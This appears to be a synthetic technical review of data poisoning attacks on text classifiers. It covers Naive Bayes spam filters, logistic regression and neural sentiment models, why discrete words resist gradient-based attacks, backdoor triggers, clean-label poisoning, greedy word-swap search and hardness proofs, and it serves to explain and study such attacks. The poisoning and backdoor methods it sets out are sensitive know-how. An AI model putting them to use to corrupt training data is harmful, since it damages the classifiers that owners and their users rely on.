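# Data Poisoning of Text Classifiers, and Why Discrete Words Resist Gradient-Based Attacks

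## How text classifiers learn and how their training data can be poisoned

A text classifier sorts text into fixed categories, such as emails into spam and ham (legitimate mail), or reviews into positive and negative. Almost all classifiers learn from examples already labeled with a category. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of those examples, or changes their labels, so that the classifier learns what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a system that wrote signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters came soon after. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

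The most refined poisoning methods come from work on images. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change those numbers a little at a time, calculating at each step which direction to move them. An attacker can't adjust the words in a sentence this way, because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. Whether this makes text classifiers hard to poison or only rules out one of several methods depends first on how a classifier turns words into numbers.

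### One review, three classifiers

Every classifier of this kind starts from a labelled training set. *Group Exercises on Naive Bayes and Sentiment* (Jurafsky, 2020), a classroom exercise, uses a set of only five film reviews, including "just plain boring" (negative) and "very powerful" (positive). Real sets have the same form but contain thousands of texts or far more. Suppose a classifier trained on such a set is given a new review, "dessert was great".

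The simplest design keeps a score for each word. The programmer Paul Graham made it popular for email: Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, counted how often each token occurred in each pile, and turned the counts into a probability that a message with that token is spam. In his mail "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a new message the filter picked the fifteen tokens whose scores lay furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them. If the scores are p₁ to pₙ, the combined probability is

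p₁ × … × pₙ / [p₁ × … × pₙ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

and anything above 0.9 counted as spam.

The same arithmetic works for reviews. Suppose an invented site has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and a word's score is its rate in positive reviews divided by the sum of its rates in positive and negative reviews. Graham added adjustments to protect innocent mail, and the SpamBayes filter smooths its scores, but both start from this ratio. An attacker then posts 20 copies of "dessert was great" with a negative label.

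| Word | Positive reviews with it | Negative reviews with it | Score | Score after the 20 planted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dessert | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| was | 80 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| great | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The attack lowers the predicted probability that the review is positive from 0.82 to 0.37, so the classifier now labels it negative. The poisoning rate is high, at 20 in 220, or about 9%, but the attacker needed no optimisation. A word's score depends only on the counts for that word and the sizes of the positive and negative training sets, so anyone who knows the counts can calculate the effect of a planted text by hand.

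A linear model also attaches a number to each word, but it fits all the numbers together. O'Connor (2024) describes the standard version in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*. The text becomes a bag of words, which is a list of counts with one place for every word in the vocabulary, and each word has a weight for each class. With only two classes, one weight per word is enough. "Dessert was great" has a 1 in three places and a 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies each count by its weight and adds the products and a constant b to get a score z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a probability. With made-up weights of 2.0 for "great", 0.3 for "dessert" and 0 for "was", and b = −0.5, the score is 1.8 and the probability of a positive review is 0.86. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, mention alternatives to word counts, such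 as a yes or no for each word's presence, or counts of short runs of characters. The choice of representation affects which edits to a text change the classifier's input.

A neural model starts from tokens, the words or parts of words in its fixed vocabulary. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, uses the review "Dessert was great" as an example. The model converts the three words to vocabulary numbers, such as 3, 9824 and 226. Each number picks out one row of a large table, and that row is the token's embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred real numbers. If embeddings had only two entries, the three words might be (0.2, 0.1), (0.0, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.4). The simplest network averages them, here to (0.3, 0.2), passes the average through a layer that applies a nonlinear function to weighted sums, and outputs a probability for each class. Working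 systems use transformers such as BERT, in which a token's numbers also depend on the words around it. Transformers still begin by looking up each token in a table with a finite number of rows.

### Loss, training and the gradient

Training sets the model's weights using a measure of how wrong the model is on each example, called the loss. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. In a worked example from *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a model gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is labeled positive and 1.2 if it is labeled negative. For the same text, the label alone determines whether training pushes that probability up or down.

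The gradient gives the size and direction of that push. It lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For the linear model, the rate for word j is (ŷ − y) × xⱼ, where ŷ is the predicted probability, y is the label (1 or 0) and xⱼ is the word's count. For example, suppose every weight and the constant start at zero, and the model is trained on "dessert was great" with a positive label. The prediction is 0.5, so the rate for each of the three words is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, these three weights and the constant rise to 0.05. The predicted probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

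Two properties of this step matter to an attacker. First, the weight of "was" rose exactly as much as the weight of "great", because the model has only seen the two words together, and it needs other reviews to separate them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, one positive review gives even the count of negative words a positive weight. Second, a word with a count of zero has a rate of zero, so a planted text directly changes only the constant and the weights of the words it contains. A false label reverses the direction of the change, and the change is larger when the model already assigns a higher probability to the true label. If the predicted probability of a positive label is 0.70, a word that occurs once has a rate of −0.30 under a positive label and 0.70 under a negative one.

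The same method can also hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss changes with the input. In a network with many layers, it is called backpropagation, and an earlier draft of *Neural Networks* shows how it computes these rates backward through each operation to the inputs. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss by changing a single pixel. Its brightness is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight is 4, the constant is −2, and the correct label is 1. The score is then 0.4, the probability 0.599 and the loss 0.513. The rate of change of the loss with respect to the pixel is (0.599 − 1) × 4, or about −1.6, so darkening the pixel by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.016. The recomputed loss at 0.59 is 0.529, which matches the prediction from the gradient. The attacker can take that step, compute a new gradient and repeat. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness,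 so some permitted value always lies within 0.002 of the one the attacker wants.

The same formula also gives a rate for the count of "great" in a review, but that count can only change by whole numbers, such as from 1 to 0 or 2.

To poison an image classifier, an attacker alters a training image in steps of this kind. But the loss that matters is that of a model the victim has yet to train, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another (a bilevel problem).

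### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes an input to fool a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the model by tampering with its training data. A spammer can evade a filter by misspelling a telltale word or adding innocent words to a sales pitch. Poisoning can also help get a particular message through, as in an example from Barreno and colleagues. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts use the same words, apart from a second "you" in the harmless one, so a filter that records only which words are present cannot tell them apart. If it trains on the harmless messages as legitimate mail, the later sales pitch looks legitimate too. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain in time, and it works less well for a pitch built on words like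 "Viagra" that already point strongly to spam.

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack has some control over the training data; an exploratory attack has none. Causative attacks are what is now called poisoning. Exploratory ones are mostly evasion, though the group also includes cruder tricks, such as sending spam under the victim's address so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox.
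- Security violation. An integrity attack produces false negatives, meaning that spam gets through. An availability attack produces false positives, meaning that the filter blocks legitimate mail.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one message or a narrow kind of message; an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class. Barreno and colleagues describe this axis in particular as a spectrum.

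Three axes with two options each make eight classes. The meaning of "availability" has shifted. Barreno and colleagues would say that a company that poisons a filter to block a rival's bid has mounted a targeted availability attack. NIST reserves "availability" for poisoning that makes the model useless by degrading it on nearly everything, and counts interference with a few chosen messages as an integrity violation. In NIST's terms, the blocked bid is a targeted attack. NIST's usage is easier to work with because an owner who watches overall accuracy will usually notice an availability attack but can easily miss a targeted one.

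Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case result that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. An attacker can in general keep a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if he controls at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples and can put anything in them. For an error rate of 5%, that is 4.8% of the data. The result does not depend on small steps or gradients, so it applies to discrete data too. However, an attacker who must write plausible email has less freedom than the result assumes.

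The three axes predate two ideas that now dominate the subject. One is the backdoor, in which the attacker plants training examples that share an unusual feature, the trigger, and all carry the label the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add hostile reviews that mention a "blue teapot" and label them positive. The trained model may classify ordinary reviews correctly but still call any review that mentions a blue teapot positive, however negative the rest of it is. Because the trigger must appear again at test time, the attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. NIST knows of no other kind of attack that requires both.

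In clean-label poisoning, every planted text carries the label a human reader would give it. This suits an attacker who can submit texts but cannot control how they are labeled. NIST considers that lack of control the more realistic assumption, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. With one exception, the targeted clean-label attacks that NIST reviews had been tested only on images. For attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs, researchers used gradients to refine poisoned images but only flipped labels for text. NIST says meaningful poisoned text is harder to construct because text is discrete and the sentence should keep its meaning, but adds that backdoors in text were "becoming feasible".

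### Routes into the training set

What an attacker can do depends on whether he controls the text, the label or both, and that follows from how he gets in.

- Sending mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the 2008 study behind much of the later work, imagine an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on everyone's mail. The attacker writes the body of the message but not the headers, and the label is always spam. He controls most of the text, then, and not the label, though he can predict it. Careful hand-sorting does not keep him out: the attack messages really are spam, and a conscientious employee will file them as such. A filter that retrains only on its own mistakes is open too, if the attacker can write messages that it currently gets wrong.
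- Posting reviews. The reviewer writes the text and also picks the number of stars. If a developer turns stars into labels, the attacker controls both. If the developer pays people to read and label the reviews, he controls only the text.
- Pressing "spam" or "not spam". On mail from other people this gives control of the label alone. Someone who sends messages to accounts of his own and then votes on them has both, which is how fraudulent "not spam" votes work. Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter, and under that design a stranger's votes do no harm to anyone else. But he also proposed that everything not deleted as spam should go into the nonspam pile. A dull message from an attacker, thrown away with the ordinary delete button, would then enter training as ham.
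- Publishing text that others scrape. Goldblum and colleagues call this passive manipulation: the attacker puts material on the web and waits for a data-harvesting program to collect it. He controls the text. The label is up to the collector, unless the collector copies it from the page, as with a star rating. NIST adds that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of some public datasets in this way.
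- Supplying a ready-made dataset. Here the attacker controls every text and every label. He will probably want to use that power sparingly, since a buyer who trains a useless model will throw the dataset away. A backdoor fits this route well because performance on ordinary text can stay normal.

Poisoning a spam filter by email shows why "clean label" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Nelson and colleagues built their attacks using only messages that would be labeled spam, even though they saw this as a limit on the attacker. They expected that planted messages labeled ham (legitimate mail) could do more, by letting spam into the inbox.

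### The datasets

Four collections recur in the experiments. TREC 2005, a spam corpus from the Text Retrieval Conference, contains 52,790 spam emails and 39,399 legitimate ones ("ham"), for a total of 92,189. Nelson and colleagues chose it because the emails come from a real source and its makers took care to add spam without obvious giveaways. They often trained on samples of 10,000 messages, so a 1% poisoning rate in their work means about a hundred emails.

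The Enron corpus contains internal email from the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator made the email public during its investigation. TREC 2005 builds on this corpus, so getting the same result on both is weaker confirmation than getting it on two unrelated corpora. Many spam studies use Enron-Spam, another dataset derived from the corpus, which combines the legitimate email of six Enron employees with spam from other sources.

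The IMDB dataset contains 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Stanford researchers released it in 2011. The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, so whoever wrote a review also set its label.

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of 2013. It consists of film-review sentences that paid annotators judged to be positive or negative, with the neutral ones left out. The texts are much shorter than IMDB's, so an attacker has fewer words to work with in each. One version of the training set has about 67,000 entries, many of them fragments of the same sentences, and the other has 6,920 whole sentences. A poisoning rate of 1% is about 670 texts in the larger version and 69 in the smaller.

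## Theory: why a gradient cannot be followed from one word to another

An attacker who tries to improve a planted text by following a gradient faces two difficulties. The first, which applies equally to images, is that the victim trains a model between the attacker's choice and its effect, so each gradient takes a lot of computation. The second, which applies only to text, is that a word cannot be changed slightly.

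### The gradient through training

Let x be the planted example and w the model's weights. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the attacker's task as a bilevel problem. In slightly simplified notation it is:

maximise A(ŵ(x)) over the allowed x, where ŵ(x) is the w that minimises T(x, w)

T is the victim's training loss, summed over the clean data and the planted example. A is the attacker's objective, such as the trained model's loss on clean examples he has set aside. In a targeted attack, A can instead measure how close the model comes to giving one message the label he wants. The planted example's own label stays fixed.

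The planted example affects A only by way of the trained weights, and there is usually no formula for those. But training ends at a point where the loss can't fall any further, and there its gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

∇w T(x, ŵ) = 0

If x changes slightly, ŵ has to change by just enough to keep this gradient at zero. Differentiating with respect to x gives

∇x∇w T + H (dŵ/dx) = 0, and so dŵ/dx = −H⁻¹ ∇x∇w T

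where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of T with respect to the weights. The chain rule then gives the gradient that the attacker needs:

dA/dx = −(∇w A)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇x∇w T)

The last factor is how the planted example's pull on the weights changes as x moves. H⁻¹ converts that change into a movement of the weights, and ∇w A converts the movement into damage. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reached the same expression from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. The paper describes H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

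A model with one weight can be used to check the formula. Suppose training minimises the sum of ½(w − xᵢ)² over ten numbers, so that ŵ is their average. Nine of the numbers are clean and average 2, and the attacker plants the tenth, which is 4, so ŵ = 2.2. The attacker wants to move ŵ away from 2 and so tries to increase A = ½(ŵ − 2)², which is now 0.02. H is 10, ∇x∇w T is −1 and ∇w A is 0.2, so dA/dx = 0.02. Raising the planted number to 4.1 should add about 0.002 to A, and recomputing the average gives an increase of 0.00205. With more clean numbers, H would be larger and the effect smaller.

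Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used a gradient of this kind to attack support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Their attack copies a training image, flips its label and retrains the model. It then moves the copy a small fixed distance along the gradient and retrains, repeating these two steps until the gain is negligible. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% already includes the effect of the false label, so the rise comes from the gradient steps. In one run, these steps straightened the bottom of a planted 7, labelled as a 1, until it began to look like a 1.

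Even for images, the steps had to be tiny, because the SVM version of the formula holds only while every training example keeps its position relative to the margin (on it, on the wrong side of it, or safely beyond it). A longer step could move some examples from one of these positions to another.

### The cost that images share

The attacker has to retrain the model after each step and then solve a system of equations involving H. For a model with p weights, inverting H takes time on the order of p³ and memory on the order of p², according to Muñoz-González and colleagues. They wanted to poison a digit-reading network with more than 450,000 weights, for which H would have about 200 billion entries. They avoided inverting H by training the network briefly and tracing the training steps backwards to compute the gradient. This let them run the attack, but ten planted images in a training set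 of 1,000 did not significantly raise the network's error. The same number raised the error of a logistic regression model from 2% to 4.3%.

Following the gradient is also not guaranteed to lead to the best attack, since A can have many separate peaks. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) call the exact problem intractable and gradient methods for it slow. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) still listed the complexity of the bilevel problem as an open challenge for attacks on modern deep models.

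In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned text classifiers. They handled the training loop much as image attackers do, by following one step of training instead of all of it. They note that they could have taken a gradient step on the planted example if the input were continuous, as images are, but had to search for replacement tokens because text is discrete.

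### No word in between

In the earlier "dessert was great" example, "great" had the embedding (0.7, 0.4). Suppose the gradient points toward a larger first number and a smaller second one. A small step in that direction gives (0.71, 0.39), but no token has that embedding, so the attacker cannot type it. If he moves to the nearest real token, he is back at "great" with the same gradient, and repeating the step never changes the text.

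Word counts cause the same problem. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang note that gradient descent does not directly apply when counts must be whole numbers. For this reason, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares its own attack with a gradient attack on images but omits the gradient attack from its text experiments.

The attacker can take a longer step, all the way to another token. To estimate the effect of this swap, he can take the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new and old embeddings, which is called the first-order score. This estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and a swap is a large one.

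In a made-up vocabulary, each word's embedding is a single number. The current word has embedding 0, and the two possible replacements have embeddings 1 and 3. The attacker wants to minimize the loss (e − 1.4)², where e is the embedding of the word he uses. At e = 0, the gradient is −2.8.

| Word at | Change predicted by the gradient | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
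| 0 (current) | – | – | 1.96 |
| 1 | −2.8 | −0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −8.4 | −6.44 | 2.56 |

The word at 1 nearly eliminates the loss, while the word at 3 raises it from 1.96 to 2.56. Yet the first-order score predicts that the word at 3 will reduce the loss three times as much as the word at 1. It also predicts a negative loss for both words, which is impossible for a square. The estimate is wrong because it assumes the slope at 0, −2.8, is constant up to 3, but the slope reaches zero at 1.4 and then becomes positive.

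Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that attacks that rely on the gradient alone do badly because embeddings of synonyms can lie far apart and common network layers have points where the slope changes abruptly.

An attacker with only two candidates can compute the actual loss for both. In an evasion attack that means running a trained model twice, but in a poisoning attack it means training two models, which makes the discreteness of text harder to work around.

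### Words that interact

A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can take 30,000²⁰ forms, or about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹. Changing a single position gives only 600,000 options (20 positions times 30,000 tokens). If every swap had the same effect whatever the other words were, the attacker could find the best text by testing those 600,000 options and keeping the best token for each position. If the attacker has to consider swaps two at a time, there are about 170 billion combinations.

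Word swaps interact in a neural model because one word can change the effect of another, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good". In poisoning, swaps interact even when the victim's model is linear, because each word's weight moves in proportion to the model's error on the planted text. That error depends on all the words together.

The made-up weights from the earlier example show the size of the effect. They were 2.0 for "great", 0.3 for "dessert" and 0 for "was", with a constant of −0.5. Suppose an attacker wants to make "dessert" look negative. If he plants the one-word review "dessert" with a negative label, the model's prediction is 0.45, so the weight of "dessert" gets a downward push of 0.45. If he plants "dessert was great" with the same label, the prediction is 0.86, and so is the push. Adding "great" nearly doubles the push on "dessert", an effect that scoring each word separately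 would miss.

### The validity constraint

An attacker who changes pixels can easily keep their values within the allowed range. If a step takes a pixel above 1 or below 0, he sets it back to that limit, and the result is still an image. Muñoz-González and colleagues make this correction in their algorithm by projecting onto the allowed set after every step.

What counts as valid text depends on who will look at it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang require only that word counts be non-negative whole numbers. They assume that the training set is too large for people to read, and accept that a planted example may not match any grammatical sentence. This requirement is easy to meet for a bag-of-words model, because an attacker can always type each word the required number of times, in any order. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their attack on a spam dataset that records only whether each of 54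 words is present, and they do not describe how to turn an optimised record back into an email.

The constraint is much tighter if a person reads the text. The words must then form a plausible message, and if the attacker doesn't control the labels, the message must also lead the reader to give it the label he needs. A bag-of-words model makes this somewhat easier because he can put the words in any order, as Barreno and colleagues did in their harmless message about buying a watch.

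Biggio and colleagues recognised in 2012 that the sender of an email can't guarantee its label and has to find a real message that produces the desired features. The features of a handwritten digit are the image itself, but those of an email can come from several processing steps that aren't smooth. The group wrote that the problem of finding such messages "remains open".

### Relaxation and rounding

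One way to use continuous methods on text is to allow fractions of words, solve this easier problem (called a relaxation of the original), and then convert the answer to whole words.

Suppose an attacker can add each of three words to a message at most once. Word A does 10 units of harm, and words B and C do 6 each. Word A also adds 3 points of suspicion to the message, and B and C add 2 each. A filter rejects any message with a total above 4 points.

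| Message | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A and half of B (best with fractions) | 4 | 13 |
| A (rounding down) | 3 | 10 |
| A and B (rounding up) | 5 | rejected |
| B and C (best real message) | 4 | 12 |

If fractions of words are allowed, the best solution includes all of A, which does the most harm per unit of budget, and uses the rest of the budget on half of B. Rounding B up or down doesn't produce the best real message, because that message doesn't contain A. Someone who started from the rounded answer and made one change at a time would have to remove A, the most harmful word, before finding anything better.

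Steinhardt and colleagues, and later Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, used randomized rounding for this step. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, so its average is still 2.3. In the example, the half of B is rounded up to a whole B or down to none with equal probability. The average harm is then 13 and the average cost 4, as in the relaxed solution, but half of the messages exceed the budget.

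Rounding can also increase distances sharply, which matters because many defences discard training examples far from their class average. Suppose a relaxed solution contains 100 words with a count of 0.1 each. Its squared distance from an empty message is 100 × 0.01, or 1. After randomized rounding, about ten of those words have a count of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average squared distance is 10. An example that was inside the filter's limit can therefore end up well outside it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang addressed this by calculating the expected squared distance after rounding in advance and applying the limit to it.

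Whole-number word counts also remove another advantage that images have. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proved that an attack on an SVM or a logistic regression model never needs more than two distinct planted examples, one for each class, repeated as often as necessary, which makes the optimisation far smaller. But the theorem applies only when every point between two allowed examples is also allowed. Text meets this condition only if word counts can be fractions, and rounding them to whole numbers then makes the repeated examples differ from one another.

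Even without rounding, relaxation gives a defender a ceiling on the harm an attack can do. In the example, no real message can do more than 13 units of harm, because every real message was also available in the relaxed problem. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated such ceilings for spam and film-review classifiers and compared them with the damage from attacks that used whole word counts. Their attacks had matched the ceiling on images, but a wide gap remained on text, which they attribute both to the relaxation and to the approximate methods they used to find whole-number attacks. The true worst case lies between the damage they achieved and the ceiling, so the gap is at most a rough measure of how much discreteness limits the attacker.

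### The best text is hard to find, but a good one may not be

Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best set of word replacements is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. The result holds even for some convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimise when the inputs can vary continuously.

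Their proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15 and the target is 20. The corresponding text has four words with those numbers as embeddings, and the attacker can replace any word with one whose embedding is 0. His loss is the squared distance between the sum of the embeddings and 20, so he can bring it to zero only by finding a subset that adds up to 20, here 4, 7 and 9. (The published proof writes the problem as a maximum, but the argument needs the minimum.) If he could use fractions of words, he could scale the numbers until they added up to 20.

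NP-hardness concerns the best answer in the worst case. An attacker needs a text that works, on one particular model. He might therefore use greedy search: make the single most helpful swap, then the next most helpful, and so on. Lei and colleagues looked for conditions under which this is certain to do well, and the condition they used is submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the best attack score available by changing only the positions in the set S. Then f is submodular if, whenever X is part of Y and position s is in neither,

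f(X ∪ {s}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {s}) − f(Y)

In other words, changing one more word helps less when the attacker has already changed others. Letting the attacker change more words never lowers f, since he can always leave a word as it was.

Suppose the attacker may change m words. Making all the changes in the best solution would close the whole gap between the current score and the best possible one. With diminishing returns, at least one of those changes must close at least 1/m of the gap, and the greedy choice is at least as good. After m rounds, no more than (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain, though that may not be enough to change the classifier's verdict.

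The guarantee fails if two swaps do nothing separately but change the classification together, because greedy search chooses each swap by its individual effect. Lei and colleagues proved submodularity only for two restricted models. One is a simplified convolutional network that processes non-overlapping groups of words and has no negative weights in its output layer, and even there the proof covers only swaps that increase every internal feature. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, which processes one word at a time, whereas the recurrent network in their experiments had 512 hidden units.

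Their experiments compared the methods in practice. Each attack could replace up to 20% of the words in a text with paraphrases. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against a convolutional network.

| Method | Emails | News articles | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 3.4 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| Greedy search | 24.9 | 28.4 | 45.0 |
| Greedy search guided by the gradient | 45.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |

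The guided method uses the gradient only to choose which five words to change next. It then tries combinations of replacements for those words on the actual model and keeps the best. On emails it took about a quarter as long as ordinary greedy search. Its lead may be partly due to the test, because Lei and colleagues think random noise in the network's predictions made the gain from changing one word at a time hard to detect. The gradient alone is clearly weak on all three datasets.

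All of this work concerns evasion, where the model is already trained and testing a replacement word takes almost no computation. The work shows how hard it is to choose words, but a proof about evasion doesn't automatically apply to an attacker whose words affect the model through training.

### Hardness results for poisoning itself

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only flip training labels. They asked how few flips would let some linear classifier fit all the training labels and also give one target example the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

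The proof uses features that are either 0 or 1, so it can be restated with short reviews. Suppose there are some points, and lines connect some of them. Each point has its own word and a negative review that contains only that word. Each line has a positive review that contains the words of its two endpoints plus the word "film". The attacker wants the one-word review "film" to be classified as negative. If it is, "film" pushes every line's review toward negative, so at least one of the other two words must count as positive to compensate. The attacker therefore has to flip the label of that word's own review. (Flipping the labels of the line reviews instead never reduces the number of flips.) The smallest number of flips is the smallest number of points that together touch every line, which is two for a triangle. Finding this number is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover.

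The attacker in this proof chooses only whether to flip each label, and never chooses a word. The same choice exists for images, so the result doesn't show that text is especially hard to poison. It also doesn't show that attacks are rare in practice. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the group's software found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after only two label changes among thousands of training examples.

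Discrete poisoning problems can also be easy. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, considered an attacker who overwrites entries in a training table, where each entry has a limited set of possible values. The victim uses naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies rates taken from counts, much as Graham's spam filter did. A greedy attack quickly finds the fewest changes needed to alter the classification of one target. The problem becomes NP-complete only when the attacker has several targets and the data have at least three features.

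A more general result counts against relying on computational difficulty as a defence. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) considers any learning algorithm and any failure that is easy to check for, such as a mistake on a particular test example. If the failure already has some fixed chance of occurring without an attack, a polynomial-time attack can make it almost certain by replacing a number of training examples proportional to the square root of the total. With 10,000 examples, that means some multiple of 100. The replacements all carry correct labels, and the attack treats the learning algorithm as a black box, so it needs no gradient. However, the theorem does not cover mistakes that a model would almost never make by chance. A polynomial-time attack can also be very slow, particularly if the attacker has to train many models.

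### What the attacker can still do

An attacker who can't follow a gradient from word to word can still use it to decide which words to try. One gradient calculation covers all 20 positions in a text, and multiplying the result by the table of 30,000 embeddings gives a first-order score for each of the 600,000 possible swaps. Some of these scores will be badly wrong, as in the example with words at 0, 1 and 3, but the attacker needs only a shortlist with a few good options, which he can then test properly. Wallace and colleagues use such scores to rank replacement tokens for poisoned texts.

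Koh and Liang describe another estimate that doesn't require any differentiation with respect to words. If an attacker replaces one training text with another, the trained weights change by approximately

−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇w L(new text) − ∇w L(old text)]

where L is the loss on one text, n is the number of training examples and H is now an average over them. There is no text halfway between the two, but one can imagine the old text counting for less and less in training while the new one counts for more and more. Each text makes up only 1/n of the training set, so this is a small change even if the two have no words in common. Koh and Liang point out that this makes the estimate particularly useful for language data. Their own check was on images: for a logistic regression model that reads digits, the predicted effects of removing single training images closely matched the results of retraining.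 The estimate should become less reliable as the attacker plants more texts, since together they no longer amount to a small change.

Steinhardt and colleagues rearranged the problem so that the gradient applies only to the model's weights, which are continuous. They repeatedly find the valid example with the highest loss under the current weights, add it to the attack and adjust the weights in response. Words enter only in the search for that example, which for a linear classifier means maximising a weighted sum of word counts within the limits set by the defence. They note that this is often possible even when the choices are discrete.

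## Experiments with hand-built messages against word-count filters

The first people to test poisoning on text wrote messages by hand or with a short script, without calculating gradients. They fed these messages to spam filters that score each word by counting.

### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

Filters like Graham's are called "Bayesian" because they use Bayes' theorem to turn word counts into a probability that a message is spam. Between 2002 and 2006, spam filter vendors argued over whether a spammer could "poison" a Bayesian filter by padding messages with innocent words. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products worked in other ways, said yes. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the padding had little or no effect. Graham had taken the same position in December 2002, arguing that a spammer would need words that are unusually common in one person's legitimate mail,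 such as friends' names or terms from work, and would have no way to find them.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, pointed out that these opinions matched what each party was selling, and reviewed the published tests. He also had a stake in the question, as a member of the POPFile project, which developed another Bayesian filter.

People also used "poisoning" to mean evasion, which was part of the trouble. Postini claimed that evasion leads to true poisoning, because a user who corrects the filter's mistake trains it to treat the padding as a sign of spam.

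Most of the tests concerned evasion, and the results depended on the choice of words. In 2004 Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered copies. He did better when he sent one user 10,000 spams, each with a hidden remote image that signaled delivery. From this feedback he worked out a small set of words that would get a spam delivered, though blocking remote images stops this attack. In the same year Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones, but neither worked against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test emails had almost no headers, which real filters rely on heavily. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that random and common words failed against a naive Bayes filter, while words more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam succeeded. Retraining the filter stopped all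 their attacks, even when the new training data included attack messages.

The review had much less evidence on poisoning itself. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, the share of legitimate messages among those marked as spam therefore roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%. Graham-Cumming examined their data and confirmed that the poisoned filter was biased towards marking messages as spam.

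He then tried to make a filter too lenient instead. A naive Bayes filter typically divides the number of spam messages that contain a word by the total number of spam messages. If a spammer can inflate that total with messages that share no words with real spam, every spammy word looks rarer in spam. Suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 1% of ham, so it favours spam by 20 to 1. If the filter trains on nine filler messages for every real spam, the word's rate in spam falls to 2%, and it favours spam by only 2 to 1.

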